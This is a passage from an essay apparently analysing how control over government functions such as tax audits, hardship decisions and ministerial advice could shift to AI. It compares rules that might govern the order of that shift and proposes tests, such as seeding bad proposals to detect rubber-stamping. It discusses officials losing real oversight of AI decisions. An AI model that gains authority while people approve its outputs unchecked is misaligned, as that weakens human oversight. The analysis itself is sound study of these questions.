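If AI research is automated first, authority shifts slowly until AI improves sharply. AI then becomes able to do all five within a short time, so there is little order among them.

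Advice to ministers produces the largest disagreement. It is hard to score because a new tax law takes years to show its effects and people dispute whether those effects are good. But an adviser has no formal power, so the law rarely restricts who may draft a memo. An AI could therefore shape tax law long before it could lawfully refuse a taxpayer's request.

Competition pushes governments to hand negotiations with large companies to AI early, because the companies have AI too. If a company's system can produce 500 pages of legal argument overnight, officials who read every page themselves will fall behind. But it takes time to find out whether a settlement was good, and the law usually requires an official to agree to it, both of which would slow the shift.

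Hardship cases call for judgement, since an official has to decide whether a family can't pay. The authority could replace that judgement with a form that awards points for income, savings and children, and a program could then process a million forms identically. The authority would have redefined hardship as a score on the form, without the program getting any better at recognising hardship. Families in trouble are also less able to resist such a change than a multinational company with lawyers.

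Tax audits show how the choice of score can redirect an institution even where scoring works fairly well. Suppose an audit of a waiter takes two hours and finds $500, or $250 an hour. An audit of a multinational takes 5,000 hours and has a 50% chance of finding $2 million, or $200 an hour on average, but the courts take six years to settle it. A program that maximises money per hour would audit waiters. If the score counts only money collected within a year, the multinational's audit scores zero. Neither score counts how many other companies would pay more tax if they feared an audit.

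Under the law and liability rule, the choice of which taxpayers to audit could move to AI early, because taxpayers can usually dispute a bill but not the decision to audit them.

### What would favour each rule

Because the rules often agree, the most useful evidence would come from cases where they don't.

| Rule | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of scoring | Among functions with similar laws and similar rivals, control shifts first where results are quickest and clearest | AI shapes ministers' decisions before it chooses audits |
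| Law and liability | Two countries use the same AI, but control shifts only in the one that changes its law or where insurers cover mistakes | Officials keep full legal authority but approve nearly everything without looking |
| Competition | Institutions delegate soon after a rival does, even where nobody can judge the results | Careful firms keep their customers, and monopolies delegate just as early |
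| AI research first | Little changes until AI research speeds up, and then very different institutions change within a few years of one another | Research speeds up greatly, but courts still lag decades behind claims departments |
| Spread of measurement | Institutions simplify a job before AI takes it over, starting with people who can't object | AI takes over work that needs judgement without anyone having simplified it |

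Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not yet significantly sped up its research as a whole, so the leverage rule has hardly been tested. When one of several similar institutions adopts AI first, that could provide a natural test of the effect of competition. For example, if one American state let AI choose which taxpayers to audit, a researcher could see whether states that compete with it for businesses followed sooner than other states.

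All of these tests require a way to tell when control has shifted. How often people reverse decisions is a poor guide, because officials who approve 99% of an AI's proposals may have checked every one and agreed, or may have checked none. A tax authority could find out by mixing deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones. It could also switch the system off for a week and see whether its staff can still decide whom to audit.
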